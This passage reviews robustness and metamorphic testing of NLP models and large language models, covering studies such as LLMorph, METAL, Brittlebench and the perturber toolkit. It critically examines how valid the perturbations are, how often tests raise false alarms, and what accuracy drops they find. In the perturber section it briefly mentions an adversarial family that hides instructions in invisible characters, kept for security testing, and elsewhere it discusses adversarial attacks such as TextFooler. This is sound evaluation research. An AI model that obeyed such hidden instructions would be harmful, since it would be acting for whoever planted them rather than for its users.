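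All of these tests depend on knowing the right answer to the altered text. In the film review, typing "i" instead of the neighbouring "o" turns "loved" into "lived". "I lived the opening scene of this film" is still readable, but a reader without the original might not recover the intended verb. Araujo and colleagues' program introduced the same kind of error when it changed "linoleic acid" to "linoleic avid". A typo in "scene" would have left the sentiment clear, but character rules that pick a word at random can alter either word.

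Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. TextFlint's example of synonym replacement changes "He loves NLP" to "He likes NLP". Both are positive, but a dataset that distinguishes "very positive" from "positive" may need a different label for each. If the test kept the original label, a model that correctly changed its answer would be marked wrong.

Replacing a word with its antonym does not always produce a contradiction, as with sundown and sunrise in the 2018 antonym test. If the premise is "I loved the opening scene" and the program replaces "opening" with "closing" in the hypothesis, the correct label is neutral, because a viewer can love both scenes.

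Whether an edit is valid also depends on the task. TextFlint changes "There is an apple on the desk" to "There is an imponderable on the desk". The result is nonsense, but it can still test whether a model identifies nouns. Araujo and colleagues replaced "alpha-tocopherol" with "vitamin E", a name that covers several related compounds. A model that marks chemical names should mark both, but in an NLI test the change could alter what follows from the sentence.

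If a share $u$ of the altered texts have the wrong label, even a model that always answers correctly scores only $1-u$. A drop of fifteen points could therefore come from a fault in the model, wrong labels on 15% of the altered texts, or some of each.

### People, thresholds and model judges

Asking people is the most direct way to check whether a perturbation keeps the meaning. Moradi and Samwald showed twenty participants perturbed texts beside the originals. Participants judged 94% of the texts with character edits, repeated words or changed verbs to be understandable and unchanged in meaning. Of the texts perturbed through deleted words, synonyms, negation or word order, 39% still made sense with the original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

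The 94% is probably too high, because participants could use the original to interpret the misspelled version. A model has no such help.

Before the models were tested, three annotators filtered the texts containing deletions, synonyms or negation, correcting labels where needed, until they had 200 usable texts per dataset. With one edit per text, they discarded 4% to 32%, depending on the dataset and the edit, while participants later rejected 49%. The number of edits may explain some of this difference, and the participants also saw texts with changed word order. Moradi and Samwald did not filter those texts before testing the models, so the low scores for word order may partly reflect questions that nobody could answer.

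The wording of the question also affects people's judgements. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, asked judges whether an altered text was similar to the original. Their answers, scored 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar, averaged 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for NLI. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues argue that two sentences can seem similar just because few words differ. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below 4, the score for "agree". One of its edits turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The two evaluations used partly different texts, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

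TextFlint's human ratings also don't show whether a perturbed input keeps its original label. Raters scored plausibility and grammar on a five-point scale, and antonym replacement lowered the plausibility of customer reviews only from 4.09 to 4.03. But "I hated the opening scene" is as plausible as "I loved the opening scene" while expressing the opposite sentiment.

People can't check every candidate edit, so attack programs use similarity thresholds. They represent the original and edited words or sentences as vectors and accept an edit if the vectors point in similar enough directions, as measured by cosine similarity. The choice of threshold can affect the result more than the model does. TextFooler accepted words with a similarity of at least 0.5, while an earlier attack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar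 checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

The stricter attack still found real faults. BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" became "films". A strict threshold can also exclude valid edits, so the lower success rate is not an exact measure of true failures.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning of the text. They base this estimate on people's ratings of individual word replacements and a probability calculation. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest.

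A sentiment test needs only the sentiment to stay the same, not the whole meaning. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people labelled the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym replacement. Their label stayed the same for 85% of the ordinary texts and for 71% of the altered texts on which the replacement had fooled a model. Most of the model's failures were therefore genuine by this weaker standard, though up to 29% may not have been. Some of the label changes could reflect ordinary disagreement, which could have been measured by having people label the same text twice.

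Language models now do some of this checking. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to judge whether the original and perturbed texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. The model judged the meaning to be the same in every pair with changed layout, equivalent notation or padding, and in 74% of the pairs with word-level edits. For perturbations that deliberately change the content, it judged the meaning to be the same in an average of 15% of pairs.

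The judge makes errors in both directions. It rated the meaning as unchanged when an edit turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". It also gave low scores to rewritten data schemas that accept exactly the same data as the originals. Tran treats the low scores for character edits as expected, arguing that people can still read the text. That may be true, but then neither a high nor a low score shows whether a character edit is valid.

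Tran also measured edit distance to check that the judge wasn't approving texts that had hardly changed. Edit distance shows how much the spelling changed, but not whether the meaning survived. All the pairs came from six original texts, as Tran points out, so the rates can't rank the perturbations reliably.

### Severity and realism

A valid perturbation can still be far harsher than anything users write. Araujo and colleagues' misspellings changed 33% to 38% of all tokens, and the SQuAD noise of 2020 altered every word it could, so results from either test don't show how much a single slip in a message would affect a model.

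Moradi and Samwald varied the number of edits per text from one to at most four. BERT lost 15.8 points on question classification with one character edit and 18.3 with up to four. The small additional loss is surprising, since each extra edit could hit the key word. Perhaps many texts received fewer than four edits, or the program changed something else in every text it processed. Running the program without adding errors would test the second explanation.

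To predict the loss in ordinary use, a developer also needs to know how common each error is. If error $k$ occurs in a share $f_k$ of the inputs and costs $d_k$ points on those inputs, and few inputs have more than one error, then:

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

If one message in ten contains a typo that lowers the score by 15 points, the overall loss is 1.5 points. Moradi and Samwald call their scenarios realistic but don't measure how often the perturbations occur, and neither do Araujo and colleagues or Tran. At best, the drops they report give the $d_k$ in this formula, but not the frequencies $f_k$.

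How often an edit occurs naturally matters less if someone is trying to fool the model, because an attacker can choose a rare edit and use it every time. Chan and colleagues replaced tokens at the same positions either randomly or with tokens chosen to raise the negative log-likelihood, and the chosen replacements did more harm in all six models. Testing with random replacements can therefore underestimate the danger from an attacker, and testing with chosen ones can exaggerate the danger from accidental errors.

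### Sixty-eight perturbations with fixed definitions

Tran complains mainly that researchers keep rewriting the same perturbations, such as the keyboard typo, with small differences, so their results are hard to compare.

| Study | What the keyboard rule changes |
|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk | One letter in every word it can |
| Naik and colleagues | One letter in one word of the hypothesis |
| Moradi and Samwald | One letter in a random word, up to four times per text |
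| Araujo and colleagues | One letter in each medical word |
| Chan and colleagues | Each character separately, with a chosen probability |

In Tran's software, perturber, each perturbation has a name and a fixed definition. A tester supplies a text, the perturbation's name, any settings and a seed for the random choices. For edits that don't need a language model, the same four inputs always produce the same output. The software applies one edit at a time, so a tester who wants several has to choose their order, which can affect the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld".

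The 68 perturbations form eleven families:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Control | Return the text unchanged |
| Words | Replace "its" with "it's" |
| Characters | Replace a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter |
| Formatting | Double some of the spaces |
| Schema | Reorder the fields in a description of structured data |
| Normalisation | Replace "e.g." with "for example" |
| Padding | Add blank lines before and after the text |
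| Context | Begin with an emotional appeal |
| Paraphrasing | Translate the text into another language and back |
| Reasoning | Present the facts in a different order |
| Adversarial | Hide an instruction in invisible characters |

Eight of the 68 fall outside Tran's definition of a robustness test, for instance because they add hidden instructions, but they remain available for security testing. An optional add-on runs ten perturbations from Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark for large language models, so that testers can compare the two versions.

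Tran previews some results on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, doubled spaces by 0.3, and easily confused words by 0.9. Confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers, but the average drop was small because some wrong answers became right. In one case, replacing "of" with "off" in a question about which item is not a form of precipitation changed a model's answer from wind to snow.

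Shared definitions would make it clear that two studies used the same edit. Researchers would still have to use the same settings and texts, and a rule that produces invalid items would produce them in every study that used it. Tran also doesn't measure how much published results differ because of reimplementation. Researchers could measure this by running several versions of "typos" on the same model and questions, with the same number of altered words, and comparing the drops in performance.

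## Stress, metamorphic and supervised testing compared, 2025 to 2026

Supervised testing checks only the model's answer to the original text, stress testing checks only its answer to the altered text, and metamorphic testing with an equivalence relation checks only whether the two answers agree. The three methods can therefore give different results for the same pair of answers.

### Five possible results

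An edit that leaves an item's correct answer unchanged has five possible results. The table shows which methods report a fault for each result, and the last column gives the number of items with that result in an invented test of 100 items.

| Answer to original | Answer to altered text | Supervised testing | Stress test | Equivalence relation | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | – | – | – | 75 |
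| Right | Wrong | – | Error | Violation | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Error | – | Violation | 4 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Error | Error | – | 8 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Error | Error | Violation | 3 |

The model gets 75 + 10 = 85 of the original items right and 75 + 4 = 79 of the altered ones. Its two answers differ on 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 items. The same 200 answers therefore give a clean accuracy of 85%, a stress accuracy of 79% and a violation rate of 17%.

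The drop in accuracy is only six points because improvements cancel out losses. With $n$ for the share of items with each result:

$$\text{absolute drop}=n_{\text{right, wrong}}-n_{\text{wrong, right}}$$

$$\text{violation rate}=n_{\text{right, wrong}}+n_{\text{wrong, right}}+n_{\text{wrong, other wrong}}$$

The violation rate is never smaller than the drop in accuracy and can be much larger. Tran's easily confused words, for example, changed many more answers than the small drop reflected.

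A tester can't convert a violation rate into an accuracy. A model that labels every NLI pair "neutral" never breaks an equivalence relation, yet it gets only about a third of the pairs right. The rate gives a minimum number of errors if the edits preserve the answer, because every violation contains at least one wrong answer. In the example, 17 violations mean that at least 17 of the 200 answers are wrong, and the true number is 36.

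Every table row with a violation also has an error in one of the two columns that use labels. A tester who has correct labels and runs both a supervised test and a stress test will find no further faults by adding an equivalence relation. The case for metamorphic testing therefore depends on unlabelled texts.

### Consistent but useless answers

Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, were among the first to run metamorphic tests on large language models. They generated 273 relations from five templates and 13 kinds of edit, and tried them on six tasks with Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most of the relations concerned robustness, and others concerned fairness, response time and variation between repeated runs. They left out correctness because accuracy tests already measure it.

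When asked for the ten main pieces of information in a text, Llama 2 gave answers that varied less between runs than those of the other two models. A consistency score alone would have made this look like an advantage, but Hyun and colleagues found that when Llama 2 could not understand an input, it often returned recommendations and manual-like text instead of the requested information.

The fairness relations added a sentence giving the gender, age, race or sexual orientation of the person asking. On question answering, all three models broke these relations about 90% of the time. PaLM gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so random variation doesn't explain its result. However, a violation shows only that the two answers fell below a threshold of similarity in meaning, not that either was unfair or wrong.

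They also noticed that ranking edits by violation rate favours edits that destroy the text. In one case, a language model asked to perturb "Atlan Jayne will leave Qantas tomorrow" produced "Atlhn Jaycezwqil jqave Qnotas aorytou." They therefore multiplied each relation's violation rate by a score for the quality of its altered texts:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\text{violation rate}\times\text{quality}$$

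The quality score is based on how similar the altered text is to the original in meaning, and it is zero if the two are practically identical. An edit with a violation rate of 60% and a quality of 0.4 scores 0.24, slightly below the 0.27 for an edit with a violation rate of 30% and a quality of 0.9. This helps a tester choose between kinds of edit, but it doesn't show which individual violations are real faults.

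### Half a million test groups

Cho and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2025 and, unlike Hyun and colleagues, checked a sample of the violations by hand. Their program, LLMorph, implements 36 of the 191 relations they had collected from the literature. They drew 1,000 items from a labelled dataset for each of four tasks: question answering (SQuAD 2.0), NLI (SNLI), sentiment analysis of film reviews, and relation extraction, in which the model names the relationship between two people or things in a text.

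LLMorph ran a total of 561,267 test groups across GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, and Hermes 2, an open model. Each group consisted of a source input and its follow-up inputs. Ordinary code made the simple edits, such as typos, and Hermes 2 made the complex ones, such as paraphrases. LLMorph compares fixed labels directly. For free-form answers, it turns each answer into a vector and counts two answers as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.8, or as different if it is below 0.4.

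In *LLMORPH*, a later paper on the program, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe a violation by GPT-4o. A passage included the statement that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question was which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but after LLMorph inserted random spaces into the text, it answered "cirque". They write that "unknown" is correct because a cirque forms glaciers and not the other way round. Glaciers do carve cirques, but this isn't in the passage, and the prompt allowed only information from the passage.

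On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of test groups. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes at 21%. The differences between relations were far greater:

| Change to the input | Required result | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pair up two sentences that the same premise entails | Not "contradiction" | 0% |
| None (send the same input again) | Same answer | 10% |
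| Change the capitalisation | Same answer | 10% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 17% |
| Use synonyms | Same answer | 19% |
| Make keyboard typos | Same answer | 21% |
| Use antonyms | Different answer | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different answer | 39% |
| Swap two people or things in a one-way relationship | Opposite relationship | 80% |

The relations differ in how strict they are and in the tasks they cover, so these rates don't show what is most difficult for models. For example, two sentences entailed by the same premise can't contradict each other, and the models almost never labeled such pairs as contradictions. But this relation rules out only one of the three NLI labels. The model's answer to the source input was wrong in 27% of the groups for this relation, and the relation detected almost none of these errors.

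The relation with the 80% rate has the opposite problem. If the model says one king is another's "father", it should answer "son" when the order is reversed. "Successor" may also be true, but a program comparing the two words could count it as an error. Cho and colleagues suggest that such valid variations may explain the high rate, yet elsewhere they list the same relation among those with few false alarms. They checked at most nine of its violations by hand, which is too few to show which account is right.

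Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, review 93 studies and report that, in general, metamorphic relations miss failures when they are too weak and raise false alarms when they are too strong. They add that language models can now write relations automatically, but some sound plausible and are logically invalid. Testers then spend less time inventing relations and more time checking them.

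### Violations compared with labels

Because the four datasets have labels, Cho and colleagues could check how violations relate to wrong answers. They divided the test groups by whether the relation held and whether the answer to the source input matched its label. The shares are rounded averages, so they add up to slightly more than 100%.

| | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer right | 53% | 11% |
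| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of the groups, and in 27 of those 37 points the relation held anyway. Roughly 73% of the wrong source answers (27/37) therefore caused no violation. This is the main blind spot of the method, and it appeared in every task:

| Task | Violation rate | Source answer wrong | Share of wrong source answers without a violation |
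|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 24% | 88% |
| NLI | 17% | 29% | 79% |
| Sentiment analysis | 25% | 18% | 72% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | 66% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published shares. The 87% for relation extraction certainly overstates the error rate, because the dataset often gives several valid relationships for a pair, and Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the label. A model that named another valid relationship was marked wrong. On question answering, the models violated the fewest metamorphic relations, but the tests also missed the largest share of wrong answers. A low violation rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is accurate.

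The 11% in the top right corner, the figure that supporters of the method cite most, is a share of all test groups and includes false alarms. Cho and colleagues treat it as a share of failures in their introduction, where they write that metamorphic testing identifies 11% of failures that traditional testing misses.

The labels in this comparison covered only the source inputs. If the source answer is right and the relation is broken, the fault usually lies in the answer to the altered text, which supervised testing never scores. A labelled stress test would score that answer, reusing the original label if the edit doesn't change the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues repeat the claim that LLMorph uncovered failures that labels had missed entirely, but the experiment compared metamorphic testing only with labels on unaltered text. It therefore can't show that metamorphic testing finds faults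 a labelled stress test would miss.

### False alarms

Cho and colleagues checked violations by hand and confirmed 62% as real faults. Their description of the method gives the number checked as 967, while the introduction and the two later papers give 937. The larger number fits the design better, because they took three violations for each of 108 combinations of relation and task on each of three models, which would make 972 if every combination had enough.

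This sampling also means that a relation the models rarely broke counts as much in the 62% average as one they broke constantly. The confirmed share among all violations could be higher or lower, so multiplying the 18% violation rate by 62%, which gives about 11%, is not a reliable way to estimate how many groups contained a real fault. The three judges divided the violations among themselves, apparently with one person per violation, so we don't know how often they would have agreed.

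The most common cause of false alarms was edits that changed too much or too little. In one, the program misspelled "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" as "apitpul", which few readers could decipher. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% occurred because the program did not recognise that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown". In relation extraction, 24% occurred because the outputs gave different but valid relationships, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II and Charles I. NLI had no false alarms from comparing outputs because its answers are fixed labels.

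The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier metamorphic studies of language systems had reported shares of up to 57%, so large language models don't seem to have made the problem much worse. The range matters more to a tester than the average. Checking twenty or thirty violations of each relation on the system being tested would show which relations are worth keeping.

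### Running the same test ten times

Language models can give different answers to the same input because they usually choose each token partly at random. Some variation can remain even when testers turn this randomness off. A single violation could therefore be unrelated to the edit.

To measure the effect of randomness, Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 groups that had failed in a run and ran them nine more times with the same inputs. Of these groups, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% in at least six. Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness is not a major concern. But 72% of the groups passed at least once, so someone who tries to reproduce a single reported fault will often be unable to.

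A single run can give a good estimate of the overall violation rate even when its results for individual items are unreliable, because some failing groups would pass on a second run and some passing groups would fail. Cho and colleagues reran only the failing groups, so they could detect only changes from fail to pass.

The edits did not necessarily cause the violations. One relation sends the same input twice, which makes it a useful control, and the models violated it in 10% of its groups. The relation that inserts random words covered the same four tasks with almost the same number of groups, and the models violated it in 17% of them. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore account for more than half of that rate. Cho and colleagues include both figures in their results table but do not compare them.

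A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and answers "positive" to the original text in 90% of runs and to the altered text in 80%. If the tester runs each once, the two answers will differ with probability:

$$0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$$

If a model chooses between two answers, giving the first 90% of the time on the original text and 80% of the time on the edited text, one run on each would produce different answers with probability $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$. Two runs on the original text would differ with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$, so most of the 26% would occur without any edit. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating each test and comparing the distributions of answers with a statistical test, which would show the shift from 90% to 80% directly.

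Repeating a test doesn't remove every false alarm. Among the violations that Cho and colleagues had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms appeared in all ten runs. The share was 46% for false alarms caused by a bad edit, since an edit such as a typo that makes a question unreadable affects every run. Repetition is better at exposing false alarms that come from comparing free-form answers, because these often disappear when the model's wording changes.

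### Accuracy and pass rates side by side

Racharak and colleagues reported accuracy and metamorphic results together in their 2025 study of in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages for sentiment and 50 yes/no questions, with zero, one or a few examples in the prompt. They wrote all the edits by hand except the typos.

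The table gives some results for prompts with relevant background facts but no examples. Accuracy is for the original questions, and the pass rate is the share of edits after which the model answered as expected.

| Edit | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, pass rate | Gemini, accuracy | Gemini, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pronoun ("Considering penguins, …") | 94% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Swap two letters | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
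| Add a demographic word | 94% | 90% | 96% | 86% |
| Add a negation | 94% | 84% | 94% | 64% |

In the first row, GPT-4o got 47 of the 50 original questions right and passed 49 of the 50 tests. If both scores come from the same run, the tests must have missed at least two of its three wrong answers because it repeated them.

The relation behind Gemini's 64%, which looks like the most serious weakness, is doubtful. In Racharak and colleagues' formula, adding a negation should reverse the answer. Their example changes "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "Would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" The two negatives cancel out, so the answer should stay "no". If they applied the formula to such questions, a model that answered both versions correctly failed the test. They say that the meaning may be "appropriately adjusted" instead of reversed, but they don't say how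 they scored each item.

Some of the other failures are more convincing. GPT-4o correctly answered "no" when asked whether an anchovy born in 2020 could survive the 25th US census, due in 2030, but answered "yes" when the question began "Considering an anchovy born in 2020". Replacing "The traffic is heavy" with "She thinks the traffic is heavy" changed a label from negative to neutral. Racharak and colleagues see possible gender stereotyping in this, but the edit also turns a statement into a report of someone's opinion. They would need to test "He thinks the traffic is heavy" to separate the two explanations.

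Adding a few examples to the prompt did not clearly help. GPT-4o's pass rate on negation fell from 84% to 78%, and Gemini's stayed at 64%. One question is worth two percentage points in a set of 50, so small differences mean little. The accuracy scores also vary by a question or two from row to row, although the original questions are presumably the same. The study is more useful for finding failures to investigate than for measuring how often they occur.

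### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost, what they miss and what can cause a false alarm.

| | Supervised testing | Stress test | Metamorphic test (equivalence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | One per item | One per item, reused or supplied by the rule | None |
| Model runs per item | One | One, and another for the original score | Two, or three if a model makes the edit |
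| Errors it misses | Those that appear only after an edit | Those that the edit happens to correct | Those that the model repeats |
| Sources of false alarms | Wrong or disputed labels | The same, and edits that change the right answer | Edits that change the right answer, equally good answers, random variation |

Cho and colleagues describe metamorphic testing as having "zero human cost", but people still have to review the violations it reports. If a company ran one relation on 1,000 customer messages and got LLMorph's average rates, it would have 180 violations to read, about 70 of them false alarms. Labelling all the messages with five votes each, as Williams and colleagues did for MultiNLI's test pairs, would take 5,000 judgements. The metamorphic test still takes far less human work, but each further relation adds another batch of violations to read, whereas the labels can be reused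 for any number of label-preserving stress tests.

In the magazine column *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026), one of LLMorph's developers, argues that labelling can't keep up with the ways companies now use language models. Teams often build a product from an existing model without collecting any training data, so they have no labelled data for testing either. People may also disagree about the correct answer to an open-ended request. Terragni is right about the shortage of labels, but open-ended answers make metamorphic testing harder too. The program has to check whether two long answers mean the same thing, and its similarity score becomes part of the oracle, as Terragni acknowledges.

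He also points out that a violation doesn't show the team how to fix the model. A failed test in ordinary software points to a place in the code, but the cause in a language model may lie in billions of parameters, and the team may have to choose between rewriting the prompt, filtering the output and training the model further.

He advises starting with five to ten relations suited to the product and running them whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes. This is probably the best use of the method. If the inputs stay the same, bad edits will cause similar false alarms before and after the change, so a sudden rise in the violation rate is informative even when many single violations are not. The team needs enough items to distinguish a rise from chance. With 1,000 independent groups, a violation rate of 17% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so an increase to 18% could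 easily be chance. A fall in the rate isn't necessarily an improvement, since a new version could repeat its mistakes more consistently.

Supervised testing remains the right choice for estimating how often a model is correct on a certain kind of text, as long as the labelled items resemble that text and the model has not trained on them. Cho and colleagues suspect their models had seen the test data, because some answers to badly damaged inputs were too good. A stress test is better when a tester suspects a particular weakness and can obtain labels, since it is the only one of the three methods that measures accuracy on altered text.

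The methods can also be used in sequence. Cho and colleagues suggest running metamorphic tests on unlabelled text first, then asking people to label only the inputs that cause violations. In their results, this would have sent about a fifth of the groups to annotators but uncovered only about 27% of the wrong source answers. A team that does this should also label a random sample of the inputs that passed, because a model can pass by repeating the same error.

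## Perturbed benchmarks for large language models, 2023 to 2026

Aspillaga and colleagues had to fine-tune one copy of BERT for NLI and another for SQuAD. A large language model can do both tasks from a written prompt, so the instruction and layout are now part of the input, and testers can perturb them too.

### What a tester can now change

The table shows the parts of a typical multiple-choice prompt and an edit to each that leaves the correct answer as it was.

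| Part of the prompt | Original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Choose the correct answer. | Select the right answer. |
| Question | Which planet is the largest? | Which plnaet is the largest? |
| Order of options | A. Mars, B. Jupiter | A. Jupiter, B. Mars |
| Layout | The question starts on the first line | Five blank lines come before the question |
| Worked examples | Two solved questions | The same two in reverse order |

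Swapping the options moves the correct answer from B to A, so the tester has to update the answer key. Earlier work cited in *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) found that models give some option letters a higher probability than others from the outset, so the order of the options can by itself affect the result.

The tester also needs a way to read the model's answer. One way is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, which always produces a choice. The other is to let the model write a reply and have a program look for the chosen letter. If the reply is in the wrong format, the program counts an error even if the model picked the right option.

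PromptBench, a 2023 benchmark later renamed PromptRobust, showed that adversarial edits to prompts lowered accuracy across tasks. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found large differences in accuracy. According to *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), researchers still had no principled way to calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt.

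### Fifteen edits and eight benchmarks

Brittlebench applies fifteen perturbations, in four groups, to existing benchmarks:

| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing function words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase |
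| Paraphrasing | New words, new syntax, or a free rewrite, all written by GPT-4o |

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice. They cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), science at school level (ARC) and graduate level (GPQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics (MathQA) and logic (LogiQA). The other two are HumanEval, which requires writing a short program, and GSM8K, which requires solving a school maths problem. Romanou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the multiple-choice benchmarks only, along with six open-weight models, which anyone can download. They ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning.

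The next table gives each model's average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in per cent, and the drop in percentage points for each group of perturbations. Each drop is for the perturbation in the group with the largest average drop across the benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Unaltered | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
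| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Of the six word-level edits, random runs of spaces hurt Opus 4.5 most, lowering its accuracy from 78.64% to 72.15%, while typos hurt GPT-5 most. Across all six, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 points for GPT-5. These edits are harsh. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and each character has a 10% chance of being followed by one to ten extra spaces.

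The March 2026 version of the paper put the largest drop at about 12%, and the abstract of the October version still gives that figure. The October conclusion gives about 21%, which matches the drop for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt began and ended with quotation marks. Qwen3-8B dropped further, by 27.3 points, when the prompt had the same quotation marks and also included worked examples.

Some of the padding results probably reflect the format of the answers. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Most of these questions have four or five options, so random guessing would score at least twice as high. Most likely, the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. That is a problem for anyone who builds software on the model, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the questions.

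### How far to trust the drops

Romanou and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by resampling the six benchmarks. The interval for the word-level drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5. These intervals overlap heavily, so the results don't establish that GPT-5 is more fragile than Opus.

The twelve edits other than padding each lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points. These included free paraphrase (4.6) and added spaces around punctuation (3.7), which barely lowered Opus's score. The three kinds of padding hardly changed GPT-5's score. The model might be sensitive to all twelve edits but not to padding, or the unaltered and padded runs might have differed from the rest in some other way, such as a setting or the test date. If the runs did differ, typos lowered GPT-5's score by closer to six points than nine. A second run on the unaltered questions would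 help show which explanation is right.

The comparison between commercial and open-weight models is less direct than it appears in the table. Romanou and colleagues published two sets of scores for the open-weight models. Qwen3-32B answers 54.8% of the unaltered questions correctly in one set and 81.5% in the other, which the table uses. The lower score seems to come from comparing the probabilities of the options, and the higher one from letting the model reason before it answers. If so, the scoring method changed the result by 27 points, far more than any perturbation did when this model was given no worked examples. The commercial models GPT-5 and Opus had to reply with only the letter of an option.

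To check that the edits preserve the answer, three experts examined 35 altered questions for each benchmark and each of the four riskiest edits (typos, missing function words, merged words and split words). GPT-5 with medium reasoning then judged a larger sample of 2,400 and found five questions (0.2%) that a reader could no longer reliably answer as before. In one kind of failure, splitting a phrase such as "greater than" changed the logic of the question.

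The true share of damaged questions is probably higher than 0.2%. GPT-5's judgements matched the experts' on 94% of the questions the experts reviewed. If GPT-5 flagged as small a share of those questions as it did overall, nearly all the disagreements were over questions that only the experts considered damaged, which would put the experts' figure near 6%. A model may still answer a damaged question correctly, so the drops can't be corrected simply by subtracting that figure. The edit that lowered Opus's score most only inserts spaces, so it is unlikely to have changed the meaning.

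Tran's language-model judge had found that only 74% of word-level edits kept the same meaning. Tran measured whether the meaning stayed the same, whereas Romanou and colleagues measured whether the correct answer did, which is the relevant question for a multiple-choice test.

### Programs and worked solutions

On HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the altered words into their programs, for example writing "numbe r" for the variable "number". A stray space like this stops a Python program from running, though a reader of English can ignore it, so the lower scores are poor evidence about language understanding.

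The GSM8K results are harder to explain. Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, although it didn't change the problem itself. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points to padding and gained 11.8 points when the prompt included extra context. A gain that large suggests that the standard prompt didn't suit the model and that its ordinary score underestimated its ability.

### Changed rankings

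Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit, and found that a single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. A ranking counts as changed if any of the fifteen possible pairs of models swaps places, so Tran overstates the result by citing 63% as the share of cases in which two given models swap.

The size of the change is more informative. Romanou and colleagues measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same. With $d_i$ for the number of places that model $i$ moves and $n$ for the number of models:

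$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

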